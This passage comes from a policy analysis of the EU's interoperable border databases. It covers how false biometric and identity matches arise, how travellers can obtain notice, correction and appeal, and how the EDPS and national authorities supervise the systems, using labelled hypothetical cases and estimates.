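Sweden's solution would make the hearing worthwhile, but it would take more time. If 1% (an invented figure) of the roughly 875 passengers who reach Brussels Airport in a busy hour produced a yellow link, officers would have about nine cases an hour. At 15 minutes each, the length of the Cluj stop, these cases would occupy two officers full-time. Slovakia warned that the MID could become a bottleneck.

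### Clearing the old records

The databases already contain millions of records that nobody has compared in this way. Frontex's ETIAS Central Unit will resolve the yellow links during a one-year transitional period, which was due to start in late 2026 under an earlier plan from the Council of the EU.

According to Norway, Frontex is setting up a dedicated unit for the work, and biometric experts from member states are training some of its operators. The operators will compare fingerprints and faces and look for inconsistencies in names and other details. If they perform nearly as well as the fingerprint examiners in the published tests, they will be a better choice than border guards for catching false matches. But they will work from records, without meeting anyone. They may be able to establish that Elira Krasniqi and Elira Berisha have the same fingerprints, but the file may have no record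 of a marriage that would explain the two surnames. The safe course would be to leave such links yellow until someone can ask her, though that would leave the backlog for the member states.

Nobody has published an estimate of how many links there will be. Romania told the Council in September 2025 that it was not possible to estimate the number of yellow links from border checks. Sweden reported that Frontex had argued in its analysis for a central team because so little is known about the number.

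The workload depends on figures that nobody has. If the databases cover 100 million people, 1% of them have a yellow link and each link takes five minutes to check, the million links would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly 50 people working for a year. If 5% have a yellow link and each takes 15 minutes, the work would need nearly 800 people for a year. If Frontex recruits for the first case and gets the second, its operators will either miss the deadline or rush the checks.

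Twenty member states supported letting Frontex help with yellow links after the first year. Frontex replied that this would exceed its mandate. Norway thought it wasteful to lose the unit's experience, while Sweden worried that some countries would come to depend entirely on Frontex. Sweden also made the best practical objection, that a remote back office cannot ask the traveller a follow-up question as a border guard can. Czechia asked who would be responsible if Frontex got a biometric check wrong and the person disputed it. Any agreement should answer that before Frontex takes on the work.

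### What a red link does

A red link records an official's conclusion that someone has made unjustified use of an identity or document. Chapter V does not define "unjustified" or state whether it requires intent to deceive. A refugee who fled on a borrowed passport might get a red link from one official and a white link from another.

Under Article 32, no legal consequence may follow "solely from the existence of a red link". Any consequence must rest on the relevant data about that person, under EU or national law. A guard who sees a red link can therefore refuse entry only if the records behind it provide a ground for doing so.

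Two things suggest this rule will have some effect. First, the MID's file contains only the link, references to the databases, an identification number, the responsible authority and the dates. None of this is a ground for refusal, so the guard has to look beyond the file to write a reasoned decision. Second, national authorities know about the rule. Sweden accepted that a link alone cannot justify a refusal, although it wants the MID to play a larger part in border checks.

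The rule matters more because the general ban on automated decisions may not cover a refusal based on a red link. A human official creates every red link, so a later refusal based on it would not obviously be "solely" automated, unless that official had approved the link without examining it.

But the rule covers only legal consequences. A guard can still question someone for an hour, send them to a second-line check or search their luggage because of a red link. The word "solely" also weakens the rule, since a guard who distrusts a traveller because of the link can usually find another doubt to write down, such as an unclear purpose of travel. The file does not have to contain the first official's reasons, so the guard may know that a colleague suspected fraud without knowing why.

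A red link can also be attached to a victim's record. If a thief travels on a stolen passport, the records of the thief and the owner may share the same document but contain different fingerprints. An official who finds that one of the two people is misusing the passport must make the link between their records red, but the colour does not show which person did so.

More officials can see red links than any other kind. Any national authority or EU agency with access to SIS, or to at least one of the databases in the common identity repository, may see that a red link exists and which databases it connects. To see a white link, an authority needs access to both databases, and for a green link its search must also have matched both records. These limits make sense, because an official who can't see the second record has little use for the explanation. With the wider access to red links, many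 officials will see the accusation without being able to open the records that would support or refute it.

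## Telling the person, correcting the record and appealing

A person who has been wrongly matched is often best able to disprove the match, because they know where they have been and which names they have used, but they can do so only if someone tells them about the match.

Daniel Reyes, a hypothetical Chilean engineer, needs no visa for a short trip. When he lands in Madrid for the first time, his fingerprints falsely match a SIS alert that Italy entered on another man, who is under an entry ban. The guard confirms the match and refuses Reyes entry.

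### The first notice

Daniel learns of the refusal at once. Under the Schengen Borders Code, published by EUR-Lex, he must receive a decision on a standard form "stating the precise reasons for the refusal". He signs for it and gets written details of contact points that can help him find a representative. He may appeal, but an appeal does not suspend the refusal, so he has to fly home before it is decided.

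The reason on the form could simply be that SIS contains an alert on him. If nobody tells Daniel that his fingerprints led to the alert, he may think that someone confused his name with someone else's, or that Italy banned him for something he doesn't remember.

The MID, once it operates, will add other events that he might or might not hear about.

| Event | Duty to tell the person | What the person gets |
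|---|---|---|
| Refusal of entry | Yes, immediately | Written decision with reasons, and contact points |
| Yellow link | Only if an EES authority checks it | A chance to explain in person |
| Red link | Yes, within security limits | Standard form with a number, the responsible authority and a web address |
| White link made by an official | Yes, within security limits | The same form of notice |
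| White link made by the software | None in Chapter V | Nothing |
| Green link | None in Chapter V | Nothing |

*Multiple-identity detector* sets no deadline for notifying a person of a red or white link. The authority may withhold the notice when necessary to protect security and public order, prevent crime or avoid endangering a national investigation. Chapter V does not require the authority to send the notice once the reason for secrecy has passed.

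Security is not the reason people aren't told about automatic white links. The legislators apparently assumed that a person doesn't need to know about a link that correctly joins two of their own records. But a link can wrongly join the records of twins like Marian and Marina, and one of them may first learn of it when an official questions her about her sister's alert.

The EES Regulation, as consolidated by EUR-Lex (2021), requires that everyone receive written information when a guard creates their file. This information covers the rights to see and correct the data, and the consequences of overstaying. But travellers receive it before anything has gone wrong, and few are likely to still have it when they need it.

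### Asking for a correction

A red-link notice gives Daniel a single identification number that officials can use to retrieve the linked records. It also names the authority that checked the link, in this case the Spanish border police, and gives the address of a web portal.

Under *Regulation (EU) 2019/818 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2019), the companion to the border regulation, Daniel enters the reference to the authority in the portal. He receives the authority's contact details and a template email with a field for his number. The portal is not designed to show him the linked records or the official's reasons.

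People with a white link made by an official also receive the portal's address, but Article 49 describes the search for an authority's contact details only for people informed of a red link. If eu-LISA builds the portal exactly as Article 49 describes, people with white links will reach a website that can't look up the authority they need to contact. The Commission could fix this in its detailed rules for the portal.

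Any member state must accept Daniel's request, so he does not have to use the portal or write to Spain. The state that checked the link normally decides the request.

| Step | Request about a link | Request about EES data |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the person | 45 days, plus 15 if necessary | 45 days |
| Contacting the responsible state | 7 days | 7 days, if the first state cannot check the data alone |
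| Check by the responsible state | 30 days, plus 15 if necessary | 30 days |
| If the authority refuses | Written reasons and information on how to challenge them | The same |

If Daniel writes to France about his link and Spain needs its full extension, Spain's answer can take 52 days. France must then use its own extension and reply by day 60.

For links checked by the ETIAS Central Unit at Frontex, the unit gives an opinion within the same 30 or 45 days, but the state that received the request makes the correction. That partly answers Czechia's question about who would be responsible for Frontex's mistakes. An automatic white link has no responsible state, so any state that receives a request can correct it. A twin linked by mistake could therefore ask any state, but would first have to know that the link exists.

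A refusal to correct a link may contain the first written reasons Daniel sees for the link, since the MID's file does not have to contain any. An official could be writing those reasons months after the check, to defend a colleague's decision.

### When another country finds the mistake

Corrections can also start with an official. If a German border guard sees Daniel's red link, compares the fingerprints and concludes that Spain was wrong, Chapter V requires her own authority to check the data in the CIR and SIS, correct or erase the link immediately, and inform Spain. Similar rules apply to green and white links. If the link involves certain sensitive alerts, such as one for an arrest or a discreet check, she must instead contact the SIRENE bureau of the country that created the alert, which then decides.

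This could clear Daniel far sooner than his own request would. But Chapter V requires the German authority to inform only Spain, so Daniel could keep worrying about a link that no longer exists.

Erasing the link may not be enough, because the software can make the same mistake again. If a guard later adds new fingerprints to Daniel's file, the sBMS will compare them with the stored templates and may find the Italian alert again. The regulation also requires a state that amends data in the MID to repeat the comparison, and to create or update a link if the comparison finds a match. No link colour fits a rejected false match, so Daniel may have to get the same match rejected again on another trip unless eu-LISA's software can store the rejection.

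Daniel has a similar problem without the MID. Italy's alert correctly describes the man Italy banned. The wrong record is Spain's refusal, which Spain must correct in the EES if Daniel's appeal succeeds. Nobody can correct the comparison itself, because it is not a record, and the two sets of fingerprints will probably score above the threshold again. For now, Daniel's best protection may be to carry the written outcome of his appeal.

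### An overstay that never happened

A missing exit record is easier to correct because the dispute is about dates. When departure queues are long, guards sometimes let travellers through without recording the exit or stamping the passport, according to Travelling for Business' *EES 90-day limit errors leave business travellers proving EU exits*. The Borders Code requires guards to enter the data in the EES even when they relax checks because of exceptional traffic, except during the suspensions allowed in the rollout.

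Suppose a British visitor arrives on 1 June and leaves a week later, but nobody records her exit. Her recorded stay reaches 90 days on 29 August, and the EES flags her as an overstayer. If she notices the next day and asks for a correction, the authority has until 14 October to reply, so she could be refused entry on a trip planned for early October.

Article 12 of the Borders Code allows but does not require authorities to presume an overstay when the exit date is missing. The traveller can rebut the presumption by providing, "by any means", credible evidence such as transport tickets or proof that she was outside the Schengen area. The authorities must then enter the date and place of her exit. If she fails to convince them while she is in a member state, they may start proceedings to return her to her home country. Someone who drove home has no boarding pass, but a signed work record or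 card payments in her home town might be enough.

The Royal Netherlands Marechaussee asks for a copy of the passport and proof of the actual journey. It directs travellers to the country through which they last entered or left, although the EES Regulation lets them write to any member state. Following the Dutch advice may well get a faster answer, since that country is likely to have the relevant records, but authorities should not reject a request because the traveller sent it to a different member state.

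Michelle O'Gorman, the traveller accused of overstaying at Faro, got an answer much sooner. According to The Spanish Eye, she found help and sent scans of her passport to the Portuguese authorities, and officials in Lisbon confirmed her count of days within hours. The case shows that an authority can resolve a simple error quickly if it looks at the evidence.

Her passport stamps made that possible. Since 10 April 2026 the EES has replaced stamping, according to the European Commission's *Entry/Exit System (EES)* (2026), so most travellers now get no official paper proof of when they left. They have to keep their own evidence in case the record contains a mistake, which they may not discover until their next trip.

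### Appealing when the evidence is abroad

Daniel's appeal takes place in Spain, but the alert came from Italy. The CJEU dealt with a similar split in *Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2020), where the Netherlands had refused visas to two people because another member state objected. One, an Egyptian man known as R.N.N.S., wanted to visit his Dutch parents-in-law. The refusal form showed only that one or more countries considered him a threat. He learned during the court case that Hungary had objected, then asked Hungarian diplomatic missions in several countries for the reasons and got none. The other applicant, a Syrian woman called K.A., had to guess that Germany had objected.

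The Court held that the right to an effective remedy, in Article 47 of the EU Charter, requires the refusing state to identify the country that objected and the specific ground, and to give the essence of the reasons where appropriate. The refusing state must also tell the applicant which authority in the objecting country can explain the available remedies.

The judges then ruled that only the Hungarian courts can decide whether Hungary was right to consider the man a threat, but that a Dutch court must be able to check "whether the applicant was correctly identified as the subject of the objection".

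Eleonora Frasca argues in a commentary that the judgment complicates the right to an effective remedy, because the court hearing the appeal cannot review the merits of the foreign objection. Someone who really is the person Hungary objected to may therefore have to bring a second case in a country they have never visited. Daniel is better off because he disputes only the claim that he is the banned man, not the ban itself, and a Spanish court could decide whether he is that man if it follows the same reasoning.

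The judgment concerned consultation between governments over visas, not SIS alerts or refusals at the border. But it rests on the Charter, and EU law also gives people refused entry a right of appeal, so a court would need a good reason to give them less protection. The Court held that national procedures must give the applicant a practical chance to exercise these rights before a final dismissal. For Daniel, that would mean a real chance to obtain the evidence from Italy.

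### Explaining a match

The CJEU's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerned a person who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The company that ran the check had not adequately explained it.

According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people are entitled to a description of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough to show which of their data the company used and how. Giving them only the algorithm is not enough, but telling them how much different data would have changed the result may help.

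A good explanation for Daniel would identify the two sets of fingerprints and state when and where officials took them and how good they were. It would give the similarity score and the threshold, so he could see whether the match was narrow, and describe what the guard did to check it. A list of template values or the matcher's source code would be useless to him.

Daniel can demand all this under the GDPR only if the software effectively made the decision. The right to an explanation covers automated decisions as defined in Article 22, as datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* sets out. Spain would probably reply that a guard decided, but then it should be able to give the guard's reasons, which Daniel needs for his appeal anyway. If it can't, that supports his argument that the software decided.

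A software supplier might object that the score or method is a trade secret. The Court has ruled that the organisation must then give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not set a general rule that denies access whenever trade secrets are involved.

### What a court could examine

On appeal, Daniel's lawyer would want the images, the score and the guard's reasons. Each could be hard to get.

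| Evidence | What the rules provide | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints in the Italian alert | Officials can use them to confirm identity | The Spanish authority must produce them |
| Fingerprints taken in Madrid | The EES does not store them for a first-time visitor refused over an alert that already has biometrics | Daniel may have to give new ones |
| Similarity score | Not on the lists of what eu-LISA must log | Nobody may have kept it |
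| Guard's reasons | The refusal form must give precise reasons | The form may not describe the comparison |
| Portal and MID logs | eu-LISA erases them after a year, unless a monitoring procedure needs them | Use limited to data protection monitoring and security |

The court could ask eu-LISA to repeat the comparison, but a newer version of the software might give a different score. It would learn more from a fingerprint examiner, who could probably establish that new prints from Daniel and those in the alert belong to different people. The court would then not need the score.

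The limits on the logs give Daniel a reason to involve the data protection authority early. The authority may inspect logs that a court hearing the appeal might not be able to use, and it must advise him on request if he seeks to correct EES data. If his complaint leads the authority to open an inquiry within the first year, that should also stop eu-LISA from erasing the relevant logs. Court cases can take longer than a year. The Netherlands refused R.N.N.S. his visa in June 2017, and the CJEU answered the Dutch court's questions in November 2020.

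If an authority refuses to correct EES data or misses the deadline, Daniel can go to court over that too. He can also claim compensation from the responsible state for damage caused by unlawful processing or a breach of the EES Regulation, unless the state proves it was in no way responsible.

A false match alone may not be enough for such a claim, because software that stays within its permitted error rates will still produce false matches. Daniel would probably have to base his claim on the guard's failure to check the match properly, or on the authorities' failure to correct the refusal afterwards. The guard's record of the check would then be the main evidence, and the less she wrote down, the harder it would be for either side to prove what happened.

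### How often people use these rights

The Marechaussee warns travellers that it may take the full 45 days to reply because of the volume of requests. People are therefore using the right to correct EES data, at least in the Netherlands, but the warning does not include the number of requests or their results.

The number of people who might need to correct a record or appeal is growing. Border authorities refused entry to nearly 7,000 people for earlier overstays between the EES's launch in October 2025 and spring 2026, out of about 30,000 refusals, according to The Connexion's *EES flags nearly 7,000 Schengen overstayers since launch*. Refusals for overstays averaged about 1,000 a month in the first four months and about 1,500 a month in the next two.

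The increase may reflect better detection of real overstays. But false ones would have increased over the same period, because a short holiday with no exit record usually starts to look like an overstay after about three months. If a hypothetical 2% of the 7,000 refusals were wrong, about 140 people had grounds for an appeal. The number of appeals and their outcomes would be a better guide than the number of refusals.

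For data covered by the interoperability rules, national supervisory authorities must publish yearly figures on requests for correction, erasure or restriction, the action taken, and how many corrections resulted. Even if the figures are complete, a low number of requests could mean either that records are accurate or that people don't know their records are wrong. The duty does not cover requests to see one's data, which someone with an automatic white link would have to make first, or mistakes that officials find and correct themselves.

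### Security and workload

Governments have a good reason to keep some matches secret, such as those with SIS alerts for discreet checks. In the visa cases, the Dutch minister argued that he did not have to ask Germany for its reasons and that a Dutch court could not review them. The CJEU agreed that the merits were for the other country's courts to review, but held that the applicants had to be told the ground for refusal.

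Secrecy is a weaker argument when the dispute is about identity. An examiner can compare Daniel's fingerprints with those in the alert without telling him why Italy banned the other man. If the alert's existence is secret, a judge or supervisory authority could have the comparison done confidentially, much as the Court requires for trade secrets.

The more common reply is workload. The Marechaussee says that it may be unable to correct or erase data immediately because some EES functions are not yet fully available. According to The Connexion, eu-LISA's director, Tillmann Keber, called the system "fully stabilised" in February 2026, but he was speaking about the central system. *British holidaymakers warned airport chaos could last for TWO YEARS* (Bunn, 2026) reports that by June a deputy director of Frontex was saying that some member states were struggling.

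Checking a disputed identity across two countries can take weeks. Correcting a missing exit record usually takes much less work if the traveller has a boarding pass, and the authorities caused that work by failing to record the crossing. They could fast-track such cases, as Portugal in effect did for O'Gorman, and keep the 45 days for cases that require obtaining and comparing fingerprints.

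## The supervisors: who they are, what they may do and what they have done

If Daniel Reyes complains to the Spanish data protection authority, its staff can compare the logs of his case with those of other cases from the same border post to find out whether the guard who refused him ever rejects a match. Vavoula, a law professor at the University of Luxembourg, regards this kind of independent supervision as a pivotal safeguard for the linked databases.

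### Vavoula's case for supervision

Her argument rests on five premises:

1. Parts of the interoperability framework probably use AI, but outsiders can't tell where.
2. The AI Act does not solve this, because the class of each component is uncertain, the register entries are secret and the main duties start late.
3. The EU Charter makes supervision by an independent authority part of the right to data protection itself.
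4. In the passenger-data judgment, the CJEU accepted that supervisors may examine the criteria and databases behind automated processing, and whether it discriminates.
5. The present form of supervision dates from a time of separate databases and lacks staff, so supervisors must work differently.

The first premise has better support now than when she wrote. She had to rely mostly on eu-LISA's plans, but the agency's *Data Protection Office Annual Work Report 2025* (2026) confirms that several large-scale systems already in operation use machine learning, though it doesn't name the systems or the tasks. The second premise holds at least for the sBMS, because of its 2030 deadline.

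The third and fourth premises give supervisors a mandate, but they don't establish that supervision protects people better than other safeguards do. A fingerprint examiner could have prevented Daniel's refusal and a court can annul it, while a supervisor usually gets involved months later. Supervision is decisive for faults that no single case reveals, such as a matcher that produces more false matches for one group of travellers or a border post where officers confirm every match. Officers see only their own cases and judges see only the ones that people bring, so a supervisor may be the only independent person able to find such a pattern.

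Vavoula doesn't claim that supervisors already do this. She asks in her conclusion whether the task is a "mission impossible" and accepts that supervision cannot replace the legislature.

### Who may do what

She divides the supervisors into three groups. The first group has two rows in the table below because national authorities and the EDPS supervise different bodies.

| Supervisor | Whom it supervises | Powers | Reach over biometric matching | Main limit |
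|---|---|---|---|---|
| National data protection authorities | Border, visa, asylum and police authorities in their own country | Investigate, audit, order corrections, handle complaints | Officers' checks, national searches and case files | Too few staff; no authority over eu-LISA |
| EDPS | eu-LISA, Frontex, Europol and other EU bodies | Audit, reprimand, order corrections, ban processing, fine, go to the CJEU | The sBMS, the MID and the central databases | No authority over national officers |
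| ETIAS and VIS Fundamental Rights Guidance Boards | The screening rules for ETIAS and visa applicants | Appraise and recommend | Almost none | No power to audit |
| Market surveillance authorities under the AI Act | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Investigate, obtain data, order corrections | The matching software and how its design supports human checks | Most duties for the sBMS start at the end of 2030 |

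In Daniel's case, the Spanish authority can review the guard's check, the Italian authority can examine the alert, and the EDPS can inspect the software at eu-LISA. No single supervisor can investigate the whole case, because he was refused only after both a software error and a human one.

The EDPS has the strongest formal powers. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists them, including the power to ban a processing operation temporarily or permanently. A ban on the sBMS would halt biometric matching at borders in 29 countries, so the EDPS is unlikely to impose one unless something has gone badly wrong. It is more likely to order that a specific fault be fixed.

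It is less clear whether the EDPS can challenge legislation in court. It has tried to challenge two provisions on Europol. The CJEU's Advocate General sided with it in May 2025, but by the end of that year the Court had not decided whether the EDPS may bring such a case. This matters for biometric matching because some weaknesses are in the law itself, such as the rule that lets countries decide when an expert must check a Eurodac fingerprint match.

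The EDPS is independent, but the European Parliament and the Council choose who leads it. Wojciech Wiewiórowski began a five-year term in December 2019, and the selection for the next term was still under way in 2025. He was still in office in May 2026, when he presented the annual report to Parliament, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*. A supervisor should not have to work for more than a year without a renewed mandate, although the delay is not evidence of bias.

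National authorities must also be independent and have enough resources for the work. The laws on SIS and Eurodac require that they have access to advice from people who know biometrics. According to Vavoula, the interoperability regulations require only expertise in general, even though they created the matching service.

The two Guidance Boards advise on the rules that flag ETIAS and visa applicants as possible security, migration or health risks, and have little to do with biometric matching. Each Board has five members: one each from the EDPS, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities) and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, plus Frontex's fundamental rights officer and a member of its consultative forum on rights. Two of the five therefore have a link to Frontex, whose ETIAS Central Unit devises the screening rules.

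Parliament had wanted an ethics board for ETIAS, but the legislators weakened the proposal. The Boards can read the Central Unit's own audits but can't carry out any themselves. The EDPS reports that the ETIAS Board held five formal meetings in 2025, commented on the method for designing the screening rules, and issued guidance on telling applicants about their right to a remedy. The Board may contribute most to supervision indirectly, because the EDPS's representative learns how the rules work and the EDPS can later use that knowledge in an audit.

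A market surveillance authority can obtain the personal data an AI system processes and any other information it needs. The EDPS has this role for EU bodies. At national level, Vavoula expects the role to go to data protection authorities that have expressed an interest. She thinks their knowledge of the databases would be an advantage but worries that their staff shortages would affect this work too. She also welcomes individuals' right to complain to these authorities, which would let the authorities learn of faults that the provider had not reported.

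Member states have been slow to put national arrangements in place, which was one reason for postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties. Border forces in some countries may therefore not yet know who will inspect their use of face matching.

The EDPS will also act as a notified body, which assesses some high-risk systems before they enter service. If a system at eu-LISA counts as remote biometric identification, the EDPS could approve it and later have to judge whether that approval was a mistake. The EDPS plans to keep its AI Act work strictly separate from its data protection work, but that would not by itself separate the people who assess a system from those who police it under the AI Act.

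### When an audit is due

According to Vavoula, national authorities must audit the use of SIS, VIS and the interoperability components at least every four years, and the EES, ETIAS and ECRIS-TCN at least every three. For Eurodac, she finds only a yearly audit, in which an independent body checks police access. The asylum offices' fingerprint checks appear to have no fixed audit cycle, though a data protection authority can still inspect them.

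"Every four years" turned out to be hard to interpret. In March 2025 the authorities discussed how to tell when an audit starts and ends (EDPB, 2025). For example, if an audit takes 18 months and the next one need only start four years after it ends, the two audits start five and a half years apart. The authorities adopted recommendations on the calculation that September (EDPB, *20th meeting of the Coordinated Supervision Committee*, 2025).

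The Coordinated Supervision Committee brings together the national authorities and the EDPS. It meets at least twice a year to exchange findings, settle unclear rules and help members with joint audits. Only the individual authorities can issue orders and bans. The committee took over coordinating the supervision of SIS and then VIS from older groups that each dealt with one database. It added Eurodac when the new Eurodac law began to apply in June 2026.

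If the intervals run from the day a system starts, the first mandatory audit is due by October 2028 for the EES and by May 2029 for the sBMS. At its first-year rate, the EES would by then have recorded nearly 700 million entries and exits.

### What the logs can still show

eu-LISA must log every operation in the MID, and an audit held years after the event depends on these records. Under Article 36 of the *Multiple-identity detector* chapter, each log includes the country that made the query, its purpose, the date and time, the type of data used, a reference to the linked data and the history of the link's file. The logs may be used only for data protection monitoring and security.

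Article 36 of the interoperability regulations sets a one-year limit on keeping MID logs, with an exception for monitoring procedures. The same limit and exception apply to the search portal's logs. Vavoula writes that the regulations set no retention period for logs, which is wrong for the MID. She reports a three-year retention period for SIS logs.

If the MID starts in January 2028 and a national authority first audits it in January 2032, the logs from the first three of those four years will be gone.

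| Question about a link made in March 2029 | Answer available in September 2029 | Answer available in January 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| What colour is it, and which authority was responsible? | In the link's file | In the file, if both records still exist |
| Which country's officials looked at it in 2029, and why? | In the logs | Gone |
| Did it change colour along the way? | In the logs | Gone, unless a recent query logged the file's history |
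| Did an official delete it in June 2029 because the match was false? | In the logs | Gone, along with the link |

The worst loss is the record of deleted links. When an official finds that the software has confused two people and deletes the link, the log of that deletion is the main evidence of the error in the central system, and it is erased after a year. An auditor in 2032 would find many of the links that officials got wrong and left in place but few traces of the errors they caught, and so could not work out what share of errors officials catch. The same limit applies to logs kept by the member states. National case files may last longer, though officers may not have written anything in them.

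The short retention period is well justified because a log of who searched for whom, and when, can reveal a traveller's movements. Keeping it for many years creates a new risk to the people supervision is meant to protect.

Supervisors can avoid this problem by using the exception for monitoring procedures. A supervisor who opens a procedure in 2029 can preserve the logs it needs, even if the audit report comes much later. Keeping all logs permanently would defeat the purpose of the limit, but a supervisor could open a procedure each year and keep a sample. The committee's discussion about start dates therefore matters for evidence as well as scheduling, because the date on which an audit formally starts determines which logs survive.

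### Would Vavoula's proposals work?

She mainly proposes continuous on-site supervision. The one-year limit on keeping logs makes the case for this stronger than it is under her own reading of the law, which might have allowed logs to be kept longer. On-site supervisors can also gather evidence that the logs never contain, such as whether an officer looked at the second photograph.

She wants each authority to have a specialised unit whose staff work only on these databases, with training from the Fundamental Rights Agency and outside help where needed. If each of the 29 countries had two full-time inspectors, 58 people would cover about 1,500 border crossing points. To visit every crossing once a year, they would have to average about 26 visits each, or one a fortnight. That is feasible, but it would leave little time for consulates, asylum offices or police stations, and one day a year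 at each crossing isn't continuous supervision. Authorities would have to choose the places where mistakes are most likely or most harmful.

The EDPS has a team for systems oversight and technology audits that works mainly on the large databases. National authorities have more places to inspect, and Vavoula writes that they have focused mostly on enforcing the GDPR. An earlier group of SIS supervisors wrote a letter about their lack of money and staff. Vavoula suggests paying for supervision partly at EU level, given the millions spent on building the systems. This seems fair, provided that neither eu-LISA nor the Commission can cut the money after a critical audit.

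Supervisors could also follow one person's data through the systems. For the twins at Cluj-Napoca, this would mean tracing the missing exit in Amsterdam, the search when the second sister arrived in May, and the face check in Romania. The Dutch and Romanian authorities would have to work together, with the EDPS examining the central records. The method suits errors that build up across borders, which an audit of one border force would miss, but it can't show how common those errors are. Supervisors should also pick some people at random, because someone with an unnoticed white link to a stranger's record has no reason to complain.

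Vavoula also suggests tracking particular users, to see whether an authority or officer handles data badly. This would reveal an officer who runs hundreds of searches in one night, but not a guard who confirms every match, because the search logs don't have to record whether a guard accepted a match.

Vavoula expects billions of logs, which is plausible because the EES alone recorded nearly 230 million crossings in about a year, and one check can create several logs. Supervisors don't have to read them all, but a small sample will probably miss rare abuse. If one search in 100,000 is unlawful, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including an unlawful search. She therefore thinks authorities might use AI tools of their own.

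Like the matching software, such tools would produce many false alerts when applied to large numbers of searches. A program that wrongly flagged 0.1% of a billion lawful searches would give supervisors a million false alerts. Supervisors could still use it to rank searches and examine only the few hundred most unusual, but it would detect misuse of the databases more easily than it would detect careless checking of matches.

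### The EDPS's audits of eu-LISA

The EDPS has inspected eu-LISA more often than the minimum intervals require, according to eu-LISA's data protection office.

| Inspection | Systems | Final report | Recommendations | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Eurodac, SIS, VIS | September 2023 | 37 | EDPS had closed 33 |
| December 2023 | SIS | September 2024 | 22 | EDPS had closed 14 |
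| December 2024 | VIS | October 2025 | 44 | eu-LISA had sent evidence on 12 |
| December 2025 | Eurodac | Expected in 2026 | Not yet known | eu-LISA had supplied over 140 documents |

For the first two audits, the EDPS had confirmed that 47 of 59 recommendations (80%) were closed. eu-LISA's *2025 year in review* claims an "overall" implementation rate of 98% for audit recommendations. Both figures could be right if the agency counts other auditors' recommendations or leaves out those not yet due. The 98% is therefore not a reliable measure of how many of the EDPS's recommendations eu-LISA has carried out. Four were still open more than three years after the 2022 inspection.

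After a recommendation in the 2023 audit, eu-LISA's data protection officer now takes part in the internal meetings that decide whether a new system is ready. He attended the meeting on the sBMS on 6 May 2025, 13 days before the service started. He is independent in his role but works for the agency, so his advice does not replace an outside test.

Both recent audits took place shortly before the systems changed. Inspectors visited VIS in December 2024, and it moved to the sBMS the following May. They examined Eurodac, which was still operating under the 2013 regulation, in December 2025, six months before a new version replaced it. The Eurodac findings on data storage and security may still apply, but neither audit could cover the shared matching service that both systems now use.

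The subjects of the audits also have little to do with human review. The EDPS says the VIS audit covers security weaknesses, data breaches, user accounts and logging. eu-LISA's list of audit subjects for Eurodac includes storage, erasure, correction and security. These matter a great deal in a biometric database, because people can't replace their fingerprints after a leak. Neither list includes error rates or whether the system helps officers notice a false match.

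Supervisors receive some information on accuracy. eu-LISA gave them figures on false hits in Eurodac in December 2025 and presented its method for evaluating the quality of biometrics in VIS in June, according to the EDPB (2025). In July the EDPS and national experts inspected Europol's use of SIS and facial recognition. The EDPS also told Europol that matches from EES searches need meaningful human review.

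Much of this work is advice given before a system or function starts. In June 2025, for example, the EDPS commented on draft rules for facial images in ECRIS-TCN. It pointed out that officials may not yet use facial images to search the system, only to confirm an identity found in another way, and that poor-quality images would affect people's rights as well as the matching.

In September 2025, a month before the EES started, the EDPS warned the Commission about incomplete records and the reliability of automated calculations of a traveller's stay. If Michelle O'Gorman's account is right, the warning had not changed practice at one desk in Faro by March 2026, when officers there trusted the system's count over her passport stamps.

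The EDPS counts 23 supervisory actions in justice and home affairs in 2025, of which 18 were advisory, three investigative and two corrective, both concerning Europol. The EDPS interprets the low number of corrective measures as a sign that advice and audits dealt with risks early. That may be true in part, but a low number could also mean that nobody had looked closely enough to find a breach. The count is also incomplete. It includes audits under "advisory" but shows no action for eu-LISA, although the EDPS finished one audit of the agency that year and carried out another.

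The EDPS is slow to enforce the rules when it does suspect a breach. It audited Frontex in October 2022 and had serious concerns about interviews with people intercepted at the border. It opened a formal investigation in 2024 and sent Frontex a preliminary assessment in 2025. Frontex staff will resolve the backlog of yellow links in a single transitional year. If the EDPS investigated that work at the same pace, it would reach a view only after the work had ended.

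The EDPS's workload has grown too. According to Agence Europe, it received 2,725 complaints in 2025, up from 555 in 2024, and most were inadmissible. Assuming staff spent half an hour on each of the 2,170 additional complaints, the work would take about 1,085 hours, or roughly eight months of one person's time, which would be a noticeable loss for a small audit team.

### What the national authorities have found

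National authorities supervise the officers who check matches, but much less is public about this supervision. Several had audited VIS in their own countries, according to the minutes of the committee's 17th meeting (EDPB, 2025). One finding was that some countries had classed authorities as "processors", which handle data for someone else, when those authorities clearly decided how to use the data themselves. A traveller who asks such an authority to correct a mistake may hear that it is not responsible, so members proposed a joint inspection of this issue.

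The committee discussed audits of the interoperability components in June 2025, a month after the matching service (sBMS) started. One authority also asked whether the components count as high-risk under the AI Act.

Their information about the older databases is also incomplete. In June 2025 some countries had not yet sent the committee their SIS statistics for 2024. The committee had hoped to publish the report by the end of 2025, but its members were still discussing the reporting template with the Commission in February 2026 (EDPB, 2026).

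In December 2025, two months after the EES started, the committee agreed to write guidance on travellers' rights, according to the EDPB (2026). Earlier that year, the Commission had prepared its EES information campaign without consulting the supervisors, although the EES Regulation requires it to. The EDPS and the committee sent comments and asked for clearer information on who can see the data and how travellers can use their rights.

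In April 2026, when the EES became fully operational, committee members reported problems with police access and "the absence of safeguards" for people's rights at national level (EDPB 2026). The minutes don't name the countries. These reports support Vavoula's view that supervisors should watch a system as it starts, since a first audit in 2028 would have come too late for people who needed a correction in 2026.

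eu-LISA's data protection office handled 39 requests from individuals in 2025. It had to reject many of them because they concerned records in SIS, VIS or Eurodac, for which people must contact a national authority.

### Does the statistics repository escape supervision?

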